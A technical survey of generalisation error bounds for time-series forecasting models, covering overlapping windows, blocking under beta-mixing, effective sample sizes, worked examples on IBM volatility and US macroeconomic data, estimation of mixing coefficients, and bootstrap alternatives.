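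Coulaud, Akbarinia and Masseglia (2026), in *Disjoint or Overlapping?*, varied only the stride at inference, when a trained model processes a series. Their models detect anomalies by reconstructing each window and flagging values with large errors, and all were trained with a stride of 1. Overlapping the windows at inference improved every model's performance, by up to 28% on average, and sometimes changed the ranking of methods. With windows of 96 values and a stride of 1, the model reconstructs most values 96 times, each time with different surroundings. Averaging the errors reduces the noise that comes from a value's position in the window. The gain comes from running the model more often and requires no new data.

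### Why overlap can help without adding independent evidence

Disjoint windows can discard useful examples. Suppose a model uses the last 24 hours to predict the next one, and the record has 18,000 hourly values. Disjoint windows of 25 values give 720 examples, while a stride of 1 gives 17,976, each with a different target and its own innovation. If the model is an autoregression, nearly all the extra examples help to estimate its coefficients. As with long-horizon returns, the benefit is much smaller if the horizon is long and the inputs change slowly.

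Overlap also lets a model train on windows with more starting times. If every 24-hour training window starts at midnight, the model never trains on one that starts in the afternoon, although it may have to forecast from that time of day. A stride of one hour produces windows that start at every hour of the day. The model learns to handle different positions in the daily cycle, but the data contain no more days, heatwaves or holidays than before.

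A sweep can also mix the effect of overlap with the effect of longer training. Five times as many windows mean five times as many updates in each pass through the data, so the network trains for longer unless the researcher fixes the total number of updates. With the extra updates, a network that had not finished learning would improve even if the extra windows contained no new information.

Improving a model does not by itself make the estimate of its error more precise. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, both training sets cover the same 54,000 points, but the first has 180 patches and the second has 896. If each patch counted as an independent example, the bound for one fixed model at delta = 0.05 would give an allowance of 0.091 for the first set and 0.041 for the second. That reduction would be spurious, because cutting the same points into more patches does not make the estimate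 of a fixed model's risk more than twice as precise.

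## Blocking: turning 18,000 dependent observations into 230 nearly independent ones

An error bound for a forecasting model needs a sample size to replace the count of overlapping windows, and blocking is the standard way to derive one. It selects parts of the record far enough apart to be nearly independent, then applies the theory for independent data to them. Gahtan and Bronstein give an example with about 18,000 windows from an AR(1) process with rho = 0.8, where each window has a context of 32 values and a one-step target. For the mean of this series, n_eff is 2,000, but their proof leaves only 230 observations.

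### Replacing the anchors one at a time

Blocking with a delay d keeps the first window, skips the next d, keeps the one after that, and so on. Gahtan and Bronstein call the kept windows anchors. From n windows they get B = n/(d + 1) anchors, rounded down.

The proof compares the anchors with B independent windows from the same distribution. It measures the difference by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between an event's probabilities under two distributions. If the distance is 0.01, an event with probability 5% under one distribution has probability at most 6% under the other.

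1. Replace the last anchor with an independent window. It lies d + 1 steps after the anchor before it, so by the definition of the beta-mixing coefficient the replacement moves the joint distribution by at most beta(d + 1).
2. Replace the second-to-last anchor, then the one before it. The windows already replaced are independent of everything else and do not affect the distance, so each replacement again costs at most beta(d + 1).
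3. Stop when only the first anchor is left. On its own it has the same distribution as an independent window, so all B windows are now independent.

There were B − 1 replacements, so the total distance is at most (B − 1) × beta(d + 1). This bound is called the coupling cost because, equivalently, one can construct independent windows alongside the anchors so that the two sets differ with probability no greater than this.

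A bound for independent data fails with probability at most delta, and whether it fails depends only on the B windows. It therefore fails for the anchors with probability at most delta plus the coupling error. Habib and Shihab (2026), in *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence*, use this to transfer any guarantee for independent data without reworking its proof, as long as the guarantee refers only to the observations they keep.

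Gahtan and Bronstein transfer a bound based on Rademacher complexity. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − delta − (B − 1) × beta(d + 1), every model in the class satisfies

| risk − average loss on the anchors | ≤ 2 R_B + 3 √( ln(2/delta) / (2B) )

where R_B is the Rademacher complexity of the losses for B independent windows. The first term on the right allows for choosing a model from the class, and the second, the confidence term, for an unlucky sample. The nominal sample size n affects the right-hand side only through B.

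### The example in numbers

In a Gaussian AR(1) process, beta(k) shrinks by a factor of about rho at each step. Gahtan and Bronstein choose d so that beta falls to about 1/n, which makes d about ln(n)/(−ln rho). For n = 18,000 and rho = 0.8, d is about 45, which gives roughly 390 anchors.

However, this calculation treats each window as a single value. If two windows start 46 steps apart and each has a context of 32 values, only 14 steps separate the last value of one from the first value of the next. Gahtan and Bronstein therefore add the context length to the delay. With d = 77, there are 18,000/78, or 230, anchors.

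Without this correction, the bound would guarantee nothing. Given the current value x, in standard deviations, the value k steps ahead is normal with mean rho^k × x. For large k, this distribution differs from the long-run distribution mainly by the small shift in its mean, and averaging the effect of that shift over x gives a beta(k) of about rho^k/π. At 14 steps, beta(k) is 0.014, so 390 replacements add about 5.5 in total, which is more than the maximum probability of 1. At 46 steps, it is about 0.00001, and the total for 230 replacements is 0.0025.

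| Steps between anchors | Anchors | Coupling cost | Confidence term at delta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 391 | 5.5 | 0.21, but no guarantee |
| 60 | 300 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 69 | 260 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| 78 | 230 | 0.0025 | 0.27 |
| 91 | 197 | 0.0001 | 0.29 |

The confidence term for this one record depends heavily on which sample size one puts into it:

| Sample size | Meaning | Confidence term |
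|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | all windows | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | n_eff for the mean of the series | 0.09 |
| 230 | anchors | 0.27 |

Of the three sample sizes, only 230 has a supporting proof. Using 18,000 would require the windows to be independent. The figure of 2,000 is correct for the variance of the average value, but the bound concerns the losses of every model in a class and the probability of rare, large errors, and that variance determines neither. Habib and Shihab warn against simply substituting an effective sample size for n, because this leaves open what kind of dependence one assumes, whether the same data selected the model, and which observations enter the training loss. The term is also ambiguous, since McDonald and colleagues use "effective sample size" for the number of blocks in a proof.

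The proven guarantee is also very weak. With squared errors of up to 36, as in the earlier example, the confidence term of 0.27 becomes 9.7 in the original units, and the complexity term adds to that. By comparison, always forecasting the mean of a series with variance 1 has a risk of 1. Reducing the confidence term from 0.27 to 0.1 would take 1,660 anchors, or about 145,000 windows, which is more than sixteen years of hourly data.

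### Choosing the delay

A longer delay reduces the coupling error but leaves fewer anchors. Under geometric mixing, where beta(k) falls by a constant factor at each step, the exact delay matters little because a few extra steps greatly reduce the error. The delay only has to grow with the logarithm of n. B is then of order n/log n, and the bound shrinks as √(log n/n), almost as fast as for independent data.

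With the usual delay of d = ln(n)/(−ln rho), the upper bound on the coupling term in the failure probability falls only as 1/log n. This delay makes beta(d + 1) at most a constant divided by n, and there are n/(d + 1) anchors, so the coupling term is at most that constant divided by d + 1. With a thousand times as many windows, 18 million instead of 18,000, the spacing in the example grows from 78 to 108 steps and the bound falls by only 28%. Higher confidence requires only a slightly larger allowance when the data are independent, but with anchors 78 steps apart, the coupling term of 0.0025 makes 99.9% confidence impossible however large the allowance.

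The remedy is to replace ln(n) with ln(n/delta) in the delay. *Geometric Dictionary Learning of Dynamical Systems with Optimal Transport* (2026) uses this delay to keep the dependence part of the failure probability below delta, which leaves on the order of n/log(n/delta) blocks. In the example with delta = 0.05, this adds 13 steps between anchors and reduces their number from 230 to 197. The confidence term rises from 0.27 to 0.29, and the coupling term drops to about 0.0001.

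Habib and Shihab point out that spacing the anchors by one mixing time, the lag at which beta falls below some fixed small number, does not give a valid bound, because the proof adds that number once for every boundary between anchors. In the AR(1) series, beta is below 0.01 from lag 16. Adding 32 for the context gives a spacing of 48 steps and 375 anchors, but the coupling term is about 3.4.

These calculations assume that the analyst knows how fast the series mixes. If rho were actually 0.9, coupling the 230 anchors would add 0.57 to the bound's failure probability, and a bound meant to hold 95% of the time would be guaranteed to hold only 38% of the time. Habib and Shihab's algorithm requires a known upper limit on beta, and they treat estimating it from the same data as a separate problem. McDonald and colleagues have published methods for estimating beta from a single record, but they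 note that nobody can verify the assumption that the series is beta-mixing.

The analyst also has to fix the delay before seeing the data, or choose it from a list drawn up in advance and divide delta among the entries. With ten candidate delays, each gets a delta of 0.005, which raises the confidence term for 230 anchors from 0.27 to 0.34.

### Keeping all the data

An anchor bound does not apply to the ordinary training loss, which is the average over all windows. Gahtan and Bronstein show that, for losses between 0 and 1, this average can differ from the average over the anchors by as much as 1 − B/n, which is 0.99 in the example. A model could in principle fit the other 17,770 windows perfectly and fail on the 230 anchors. An analyst can still train on every window and compute the loss on the anchors, since the bound holds for all models in the class at once, but that estimate of the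 risk ignores almost 99% of the losses.

Gahtan and Bronstein mention averaging the losses within blocks as a possible way round this, and older proofs already do so. Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, extended the theory of classes with finite VC dimension to dependent data by coupling the sequence with independent blocks. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, used the same technique, which they credit to Yu and Bernstein, to derive the first bounds for dependent data based on Rademacher complexity. Their proof uses every window:

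1. Cut the record into 2μ consecutive blocks of a windows each, and separate the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones.
2. The training loss is the average of the loss on the odd blocks and the loss on the even blocks. If the risk of some model exceeds its training loss by more than ε, its risk must also exceed its loss on at least one of the two halves by more than ε.
3. Because the series is stationary, this is equally likely for both halves. It is therefore enough to bound the probability for the odd blocks and double it.
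4. An even block of a windows separates each odd block from the next. Replacing the odd blocks with independent ones costs at most (μ − 1) × beta(a), or twice that after the doubling.
5. Treat the average loss of each block as one observation, and apply the theory for independent data to the μ averages.

For losses between 0 and 1, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − delta, every model satisfies

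risk ≤ training loss + complexity term + √( ln(2/delta′) / (2μ) )

where delta′ is delta − 2(μ − 1) × beta(a), and the bound is valid only if delta′ is positive. The windows within a block can depend on one another in any way. Mohri and Rostamizadeh also show that the complexity of the block averages is at most that of μ independent single windows, so the complexity term is no larger than if each block had contributed just one window.

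For forecasting models with a fixed memory, McDonald and colleagues express the coupling term using the raw series. A model that uses the last 32 values shortens the gap between blocks from a to a − 32, so the blocks must be longer than the model's memory.

In the AR(1) example, blocks of 78 windows give μ = 115, half the number of anchors, because each half of the argument uses every second block only as a spacer. The confidence term is 0.13, which is smaller than the 0.27 for 230 anchors only because Gahtan and Bronstein multiply their term by 3. Mohri and Rostamizadeh need that factor only when they compute the complexity from the data, which introduces a second source of random error. Gahtan and Bronstein's formula uses the expected complexity, so a factor of 1 is enough and would reduce their confidence term to 0.09. With a factor of 1 in both bounds, the bound for the ordinary training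 loss is about 1.4 times as wide as the bound for the anchor loss.

When the complexity comes from the data, the confidence term for 115 blocks is 0.42. The complexity term can be much larger still. Habib and Shihab apply the theorem to voting classifiers, which take a weighted vote among simpler classifiers. They bound the error rate by the share of training examples on which the vote is wrong or wins by no more than a margin θ, plus a complexity term of

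(4/θ) √( 2 ln(2N) / μ )

for N simpler classifiers, plus the confidence term. With 100 classifiers, a margin of 0.5 and 115 blocks, the complexity term is 2.4, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### Slower mixing

If beta(k) falls only as a power of the lag, k^(−r), blocking reduces the sample size by much more than a logarithmic factor. With k steps between anchors, there are n/k anchors and the coupling term is about (n/k) × k^(−r), or n/k^(1+r). To keep this term constant as n grows, k has to grow as n^(1/(1+r)), so B grows as n^(r/(1+r)).

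The table gives the largest number of anchors for which the coupling term stays below 0.01, taking beta(k) to be exactly k^(−r), or 0.8^k in the last row, and ignoring the length of the windows.

| Mixing | Anchors from 18,000 observations | Anchors from 18 million |
|---|---|---|
| k^(−1) | 13 | 424 |
| k^(−2) | 147 | 14,800 |
| k^(−3) | 486 | 87,400 |
| 0.8^k | 375 | 234,000 |

With r = 1, a thousand times as much data gives only 32 times as many anchors. At 18,000 observations, mixing at the rate k^(−3) leaves more anchors than mixing at the geometric rate 0.8^k, because 0.8^k is larger than k^(−3) at lags of a few dozen steps. In longer records, the geometric rate leaves more anchors.

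Mohri and Rostamizadeh work out the polynomial case for kernel classifiers, which compare each new input with the training examples through a similarity function. They let the number of blocks grow as n^((2r+1)/(2r+4)). For r = 2 the exponent is 0.625, slightly below the 0.667 in the formula above, so the coupling term shrinks as n grows, but only as n^(−1/8). A thousand times as much data divides it by 2.4. Their bound converges only if r is greater than 1.

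Training losses can converge to the risk faster than a bound proportional to 1/√B, where B is the number of blocks. For classes with finite VC dimension and mixing slightly faster than k^(−s), Yu obtained a rate of n^(−s/(1+s)), uniformly over the class. At s = 1 this is n^(−1/2), the same as for independent data, whereas the 1/√B bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Yu's result gives only the rate, not a numerical allowance for a record of a given length.

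### When the deflation is unavoidable

*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) calls dividing n by a block length k "sample size deflation" and explains that it corresponds to a worst case in which the record repeats every data point k times. With k = 78, an 18,000-row record would contain about 230 different rows.

Repetition can also be irregular. Habib and Shihab study a "sticky" chain, which at each step keeps its current value with probability 1 − 1/k and otherwise draws a new one. Any function of the value has a tau of 2k − 1. With k = 10, 18,000 steps contain about 1,800 separate draws, but n_eff is only about 950, because the runs have unequal lengths and a few long ones dominate the average. They prove that for such chains no valid guarantee for a fixed voting classifier can shrink faster than √(k/n), so a bound that divides n by k is correct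 up to a constant.

An AR(1) series with rho = 0.8 is far from this worst case, and the losses of its best one-step forecast are independent. The blocking proof does not use this independence, because it covers every model in the class and measures the dependence between windows instead of between losses. If the values are continuous, beta equals 1 for windows up to 32 steps apart, because they share at least one value and the earlier window therefore determines part of the later one. Of the 78 steps between anchors, 32 are needed only because of this overlap. But shared inputs alone may barely reduce the effective sample size, as the forecasts from 36-month average returns showed.

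The proof also wastes data by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the blocks, because that inequality uses only the range of each observation. The average of 78 losses between 0 and 1 is still between 0 and 1, so each block counts as one observation. If all 18,000 windows were independent, block averages would vary much less than single losses, but the sample size in the bound would still be the number of blocks. Ziemann and colleagues show that Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, avoids this waste for a single average. The block length then appears only in a smaller term that shrinks as 1/n. Extending this to a whole class of models is harder, because a simple union bound brings back the reduced sample size. They manage it for squared loss and many common classes, with a leading error term that keeps the full n.

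## Bounding the error of volatility and macroeconomic forecasts

The blocking examples assumed that the analyst knows how fast the series mixes and that the loss has a fixed upper limit, but neither is usually true of real data. In their 2017 paper on nonparametric risk bounds, McDonald and colleagues made the fullest attempt to compute a generalisation bound for real series. They applied it to forecasts of a share price's volatility and of the US economy, and in both cases the bound was far above the training error.

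### The bound for models with a fixed memory

Consider a class of models that forecast the next value from the last p values. A record of n = 2μa + p values gives 2μ blocks of length a. With probability at least 1 − delta, every model in the class satisfies

risk ≤ training error + M e² √( C (4 − ln C) / 2 )

C = 4 [ ln G + ln(8/delta′) ] / μ

- μ is the block count. As in the blocking proof, every second block serves only as a spacer.
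- G is the growth function, the largest number of different patterns that the class can produce when one marks each of n losses as above or below a threshold. For autoregressions with p lags, it is at most (2en/(p+1))^(p+1), where e is 2.718, so ln G grows only with the logarithm of n.
- M is an upper limit on the root mean square of the loss, for any model in the class. It replaces the requirement that losses lie between 0 and 1, so the bound also covers forecast errors with no upper limit.
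- delta′ is delta − 2μ beta(a − p) and, as in Mohri and Rostamizadeh's bound, has to be positive.

The factor e², about 7.4, appears to be a mistake. The theorem behind the bound rests on an older result in which the allowance is x√(2 + ln(1/x)) times M, with x² = C. This equals M√(C(4 − ln C)/2), which has no factor of e². The published bound is still valid, but about seven times looser than the theorem requires.

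### IBM's volatility

McDonald and colleagues used IBM's daily returns from January 1962 to October 2011, a total of 12,541 days. Their model uses the logarithm of the squared return, so they removed 688 days on which the price did not change, leaving 11,853.

In the stochastic volatility model, each return is random noise multiplied by an unobserved volatility level. The logarithm of this level follows an AR(1) process with an estimated rho of 0.996. The logarithm of the squared return is the log-volatility plus noise. A Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of a hidden quantity after each observation, produces the forecasts. The alternatives are an autoregression with two lags, AR(2), and a forecast that always equals the overall mean. The loss is the absolute error of the forecast log squared return.

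| Model | Block count | Training error | AIC relative to the mean | Risk bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic volatility | 538 | 1.44 | −2,816 | 15.92 |
| AR(2) | 538 | 1.49 | −348 | 15.00 |
| Mean | 658 | 1.51 | 0 | 12.63 |

On a logarithmic scale, an error of 1.44 means the forecast of the squared return is off by a factor of about 4, and an error of 15.92 would mean a factor of about 8 million.

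The volatility model's forecasts use the whole past, so the fixed-memory bound does not apply to them directly. McDonald and colleagues cut the memory to two days and add a correction for the days they ignore. The AR(2) has the same block count and complexity, so comparing the two bounds implies that this correction adds about 1.0.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) strongly favours the volatility model, but the error bound is lowest for forecasting the mean. McDonald and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the lowest bound, and they suspect that the volatility model is overfitting.

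### How much of the bound comes from dependence

One can recalculate the formula with different sample sizes, with and without the extra factor. For the AR(2), ln G is 29.9 and M is 2.22, which is the standard deviation of the noise in the volatility model.

| Calculation | AR(2) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 15.00 | 12.63 |
| Formula as printed | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| Formula as printed, with 11,853 in place of the block count | 5.2 | 4.1 |
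| Without e² | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Without e², with 11,853 in place of the block count | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Blocking multiplies the AR(2)'s allowance by 3.7, and the factor e² multiplies it by 7.4. Even if the days were independent, the printed formula would give a bound more than three times the training error.

Most of these bounds are no tighter than the limit that the assumption about M already implies. The mean of a non-negative quantity never exceeds its root mean square, so if the root mean square of the loss is at most 2.22, the risk is at most 2.22 too. That limit needs no data, and only the last row of the table improves on it. With blocks of 11 days, the corrected AR(2) bound would fall below 2.22 only with about 129,000 trading days of data, or more than 500 years.

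The bound is lower for the mean even when all 11,853 days count as independent, so dependence does not explain the preference for the mean either. The preference is also not evidence of overfitting, because a high upper limit on the risk does not show that the risk is high. Fitting three coefficients by least squares to 538 independent observations typically makes the training error about 1% lower than the risk, whereas the volatility model's training error is 5% lower than that of the mean.

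### The US economy

The macroeconomic example uses 245 quarters of US data, from 1948 to 2010, on output, consumption, investment and hours worked. The forecasts come from a real business cycle model, which treats booms and recessions as the economy's response to random shocks. The loss is the length of the vector of the four forecast errors.

McDonald and colleagues estimated that dependence disappears after four quarters. With blocks of five quarters, the block count is about 25. The smallest model to which they could apply the bound predicts each of the four series from the previous quarter's values of all four, and its growth function is at most (en)⁸. With M = 0.1, the bound is 2.29, compared with a training error of 0.046.

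McDonald and colleagues describe the bound as three orders of magnitude larger than the training error, but it is 50 times the training error. Without the factor e², the bound falls to about 0.46, or ten times the training error. As before, M = 0.1 already guarantees a risk of at most 0.1. Even with 245 independent quarters and the corrected formula, the bound would be at least 0.18. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that the record is too short for a useful bound, regardless of the dependence.

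The estimate that dependence ends after four quarters is also fragile. Even if each series is recorded only as high or low, two quarters have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of values, but the data contain only 241 pairs of quarters four steps apart.

### Estimating beta from a single record

Before 2011 no method existed for estimating beta-mixing coefficients from data, according to *Estimating β-mixing coefficients* (2011), which introduced one. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms*, developed it further. The method compares how often pairs of values occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

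1. Choose a memory length p, and represent the past and the future by stretches of p values each.
2. Make a histogram of all stretches of p consecutive values in the record.
3. Make a second histogram of all pairs of stretches separated by the lag of interest.
4. For each cell of the second histogram, take the absolute difference between the observed share of pairs and the product of the two separate shares. Add up these differences and divide by two.

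Suppose that half of all days are calm and half are volatile. If days ten apart were independent, each of the four combinations of calm and volatile would occur 25% of the time. If calm–calm and volatile–volatile instead each occur 30% of the time and the two mixed combinations 20% each, all four frequencies differ from their values under independence by 0.05. The estimate of beta(10) is half the sum of these differences, or ½ × 4 × 0.05 = 0.10.

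The estimate of beta depends on the number of bins, which McDonald and colleagues choose by creating artificial series with a known beta. At each step, a series repeats its last stretch of data with probability one half and otherwise draws a new stretch at random from the observed data. They then use the bin width that estimates the known beta with the least variance.

If the series is a Markov process with a memory of at most p steps, the error of the estimate shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. For other series, the estimate converges to the true value only if p grows slowly with n, and the rate of convergence is unknown.

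A short memory p makes the estimate of beta too low, because beta compares the whole past with the whole future, and stretches of p values miss part of the dependence. Noise makes the estimate too high at long lags, because it cannot be negative. In simulations of a two-state chain with 1,000 steps, the estimates were accurate up to lag 5, where beta is 0.014, and too high at longer lags. For an AR(1) process with rho = 0.5, estimation remained difficult even with a million values.

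They also estimated beta for daily recession indicators in six countries. The record has 19,288 days, but the indicators come from monthly and quarterly statistics, so it contains far fewer than 19,288 separate observations. With 20 days of memory, the second histogram has 2²⁴⁰ cells, nearly all of them empty, and the estimates seemed strongly biased upwards.

### Testing the estimate for IBM

For IBM, the method gave a beta of 0.017 at lag 8 and zero at all longer lags. McDonald and colleagues note that zero is presumably too low, but they use it to compute the bound. Using zero with a memory of two days allows blocks of 11 days.

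The bound is very sensitive to this choice. The term 2μ beta has to stay below 0.05, so with μ = 538 blocks, beta has to be smaller than 0.00005. If beta at lag 9 were 0.017, the dependence would add about 18 to the bound on the failure probability, and there would be no guarantee. The estimator is not precise enough to distinguish 0.00005 from zero with 11,853 observations, since even 1/√n is 0.009.

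The estimate of zero implies that volatility today is independent of volatility nine trading days later. This is inconsistent with the fitted volatility model, in which rho is 0.996 and a shock to log-volatility takes about 173 trading days, or eight months, to fall by half.

Single days show little of this persistence because they are so noisy. In the fitted model, log-volatility has a variance of about 0.38 and the noise a variance of 4.93, so log squared returns on different days have a correlation of at most 0.07. If the noise is treated as Gaussian, beta between single days is about 0.02 at lag 8, close to the estimate of 0.017. It would be almost the same at lag 9, not zero. A long stretch of past returns gives a much better estimate of current volatility than a single day does. Under the same Gaussian approximation, beta between the whole past and the whole future at lag 9 is about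 0.3.

The effective sample size for the mean of the log squared returns gives another check. Their autocorrelation at lag k is about 0.07 × 0.996^k, which is small but lasts for hundreds of days, so tau is about 36 and n_eff is about 330. If the 538 blocks were independent, n_eff would be at least 538, because the average of a block never has a higher variance than a single value. The block count was meant as a cautious substitute for n, but it is higher than the n_eff for a simple mean.

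The fitted model also determines how many blocks are justified. The returns cannot be more dependent than the hidden volatility, for which beta at long lags is about 0.996^k/π. Keeping 2μ beta below 0.05 therefore requires blocks of more than 1,000 days, and the record is long enough for only five. C is then about 29, but the theorem applies only if C is below e³, or about 20, so five blocks give no bound.

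The persistence of 0.996 is an estimate. If IBM's volatility shifted between levels over these fifty years, the shifts could have inflated that estimate, but they would also violate the bound's assumption of stationarity.

### Computing beta from a fitted model

Another option is to fit a model to the series and calculate beta from it. McDonald and colleagues did this in their 2011 paper on autoregressive models, which forecasts daily changes in the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds. The record covers 12,150 days, from January 1962 to August 2010. They fitted an autoregression with many lags and Gaussian errors, and calculated from it that seven-day blocks were long enough, which gave a block count of 867.

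"Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models" uses a bound like Mohri and Rostamizadeh's, with a measure of complexity that exploits stationarity. A stationary AR(1) process must have a coefficient between −1 and 1, and a similar restriction applies to models with more lags. These restrictions limit the size of the model class without any further penalty on the coefficients.

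The bound was lowest for an AR(1) model, whereas AIC chose 36 lags. When squared errors were capped at 0.05, the AR(1) model's risk was at most 0.0079 with 95% confidence. The confidence term accounts for about 0.0075 of this, so the data and the model have little influence on the total. Although the bound applies to the average squared error, a forecast of no change would have had a squared error above 0.0079 on only three days in the whole record.

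A Gaussian autoregression does not capture the clustering of volatile days, which is why forecasters usually model interest rates with GARCH, as the paper notes. Blocks of seven days are therefore probably too short here as well.

### Newer estimators

Later work estimates mixing coefficients under weaker assumptions or with explicit error rates. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) constructs estimators that converge for any stationary ergodic series, even one that is not mixing. In an ergodic series, long-run averages converge to their expected values.

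*Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (Grünewälder and Khaleghi, 2024) gives error rates for estimating the mixing coefficients of Markov processes that forget their starting point at a geometric rate. If the process has finitely many states, the expected error shrinks as log(n)/√n. For continuous values, the rate depends on the smoothness of the joint density, and is log(n)/n^(1/4) for the least smooth densities the paper considers. These rates do not apply directly to IBM's returns, which are not a Markov process in the volatility model.

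*Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ₁-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (2026) estimates the sum of the phi-mixing coefficients over all lags from one record. Phi is stricter than beta because it uses the worst possible past, while beta averages over pasts.

The main obstacle to blocking bounds remains even with better estimators. Ignoring constants, an estimator with error 1/√n would need 400 million observations, or more than a million years of daily data, to reach an error of 0.00005. In practice an analyst has to assume a shape for the decay of beta, such as geometric decay, and extrapolate from the short lags at which estimation works. For IBM, the extrapolation would depend on how well the short lags reveal the slow movements in volatility.

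### Bounds without mixing coefficients

McDonald and Shalizi (2011), in *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences*, try to avoid mixing coefficients altogether. They argue that the ordinary Rademacher complexity, calculated with the nominal sample size, bounds the expected gap for any stationary series. Their proof compares each observation with a substitute drawn from the same distribution given the past.

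The result cannot hold in this generality. A counterexample is a chain of fair coin tosses, like those Habib and Shihab study, that keeps its value (0 or 1) with probability 0.99 at each step. One model always forecasts 0, another always forecasts 1, and the loss is the absolute error. With 10,000 steps, the expected value of the larger of the two models' gaps is about 0.056, but the Rademacher complexity in their definition is only 0.008. The flaw is probably that the substitutes measure how far the losses stray from their expected values given the past, and in a persistent series those expected values can differ from the long-run risk for a long time.

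*Empirical risk minimization for time series* (Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas, 2024) gives performance bounds for one-step forecasts from models chosen by minimising the training loss.

### Bootstrapping the generalisation gap

Lunde and Shalizi (2017), in *Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series*, criticise the mixing bounds because they have to hold for a very wide range of processes at once, which often makes them extremely conservative. Their alternative estimates the distribution of the gap for the series at hand, by resampling it:

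1. Fit the model to the series and compute its training error.
2. Cut the series into overlapping windows. Draw blocks of consecutive windows at random, with replacement, until there are enough for a training set, and do the same for a test set. The series wraps around from its end to its beginning, so every window is equally likely to appear.
3. Fit the model to the resampled training set, and subtract its training error from its error on the test set.
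4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and take the 95th percentile of the differences.
5. Add this percentile to the training error from step 1.

The method accounts for dependence through the length of the blocks, which keep neighbouring windows together. It needs neither a complexity measure nor a block count. Lunde and Shalizi choose the block length using an existing rule designed for estimating a mean. In simulations, this rule performed about as well as the best fixed length.

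"Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series" proves that a bootstrap confidence interval for a model's forecast risk reaches the intended coverage as the record grows, even if the model is wrong. The proof requires bounded data, a smooth loss and estimator, and mixing coefficients that fall at roughly a cubic rate or faster. Autoregressions fitted by least squares satisfy the smoothness conditions. Unlike a blocking bound, the result gives no guarantee for a record of a particular length.

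Simulations of shorter records used three kinds of series with 50 to 1,000 values, and fitted autoregressions that did not match the true process. For an ARMA series, coverage was close to the target even in small samples. For a series with volatility clustering and one that switches between regimes, coverage was poor in small samples but reached the target at 1,000 values. The ARMA result is hard to interpret because both autoregressive coefficients are given as 0.5. They add up to 1, so the series would not be stationary and the theorem would not apply.

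Long-lasting dependence is also a problem for the bootstrap. The theorem allows the block length to grow no faster than √n, which is 109 for IBM's 11,853 days. In the fitted volatility model, blocks of 109 days capture a tau of only about 7.6 for the mean of the log squared returns, instead of 36, so a bootstrap standard error for that mean would be about 2.2 times too small. The theorem also allows the block length to be multiplied by a constant, but blocks several times longer than the 173-day half-life would leave only a few dozen separate stretches of data to resample.

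## Series that switch regimes and panels of related series

A series that switches between long-lasting states, as an economy does between growth and recession, can have few independent pieces in a long record, like IBM's slow-moving volatility. Data sets with many series can have the same problem, because series that move together repeat much of the same information.

### Counting switches

Suppose a series has two states, coded +1 and −1, and moves to the other state with probability 0.01 at each step. Each step multiplies the expected value of the state by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the autocorrelation at lag k is 0.98^k. This is the ACF of an AR(1) process with rho = 0.98, and tau is 1.98/0.02 = 99. For estimating the share of time spent in each state, 10,000 steps are therefore equivalent to about 101 independent observations, which give a standard error of five percentage points. In general,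 a switching probability p gives a tau of (1 − p)/p, so n_eff is slightly more than np, the expected number of switches, which is 100 in this example.

The match depends on the two states being equally persistent. If the series enters a crisis with probability 0.01 and leaves it with probability 0.05, the autocorrelation at lag k is 0.94^k and 10,000 steps give an n_eff of 309. Those steps contain only about 83 crises from which a forecaster can learn how crises begin.

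The effective sample size for a model's risk depends on how much its loss differs between states. Suppose a classifier is wrong 20% of the time in one state and 50% in the other, and its errors are otherwise independent. The state then explains about 10% of the variance of the loss. Tau is 10.7, so 10,000 steps have an effective sample size of about 935. If the classifier were equally accurate in both states, n_eff would be 10,000.

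### A sample size from the transition matrix

The June 2026 paper *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* computes a block count directly from the probabilities of switching between two states, calm and crisis. The probability of moving from calm to crisis is p01, and the probability of moving back is p10.

1. Add the two probabilities to get the spectral gap, g = p01 + p10. The dependence between states k steps apart is at most C(1 − g)^k, where C is 1 divided by the long-run share of the rarer state.
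2. Choose a block length of ln(nC)/g, rounded up, so that this dependence is at most 1/n.
3. Count the blocks. There are at least n × g/(ln(nC) + 2), which the paper calls the effective sample size.

With both probabilities at 0.01 and n = 10,000, g is 0.02 and C is 2. The blocks are 496 steps long, so the record contains 20 of them, and the formula in step 3 guarantees an n_eff of at least 16.8. The confidence term, 3√(ln(2/delta)/(2n_eff)), is then 0.99 at delta = 0.05, almost as large as the maximum possible loss of 1. This is probably too low, because Mohri and Rostamizadeh's proof uses every second block only as a spacer. That leaves ten blocks, which raises the term to 1.29.

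The theorem assumes a stationary two-state Markov chain with p01 + p10 at most 1, a loss between 0 and 1, and a calm state today. The formula also requires that examples depend on one another only through the regimes. Features such as past returns and recent volatility violate this condition, because neighbouring examples share data even within one regime.

The bound has a second part, which does not shrink with n. If π is the share of crisis steps in the training data, and R0 and R1 are a model's risks in calm and crisis, then

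risk tomorrow − risk on the training mixture = (p01 − π)(R1 − R0)

In the example, the classifier's risk is 35% on the training mixture, but its risk tomorrow is 20.3% if today is calm and 49.7% if today is a crisis step. The bound replaces R1 − R0 with a measure of how easily the models can tell the two regimes apart, plus the smallest sum of errors in the two regimes that one model can achieve. That sum is close to 1 for next-day market direction, where even good models are wrong almost half the time. The resulting penalty is larger than |p01 − π|, which is the largest the true difference in risk can be.

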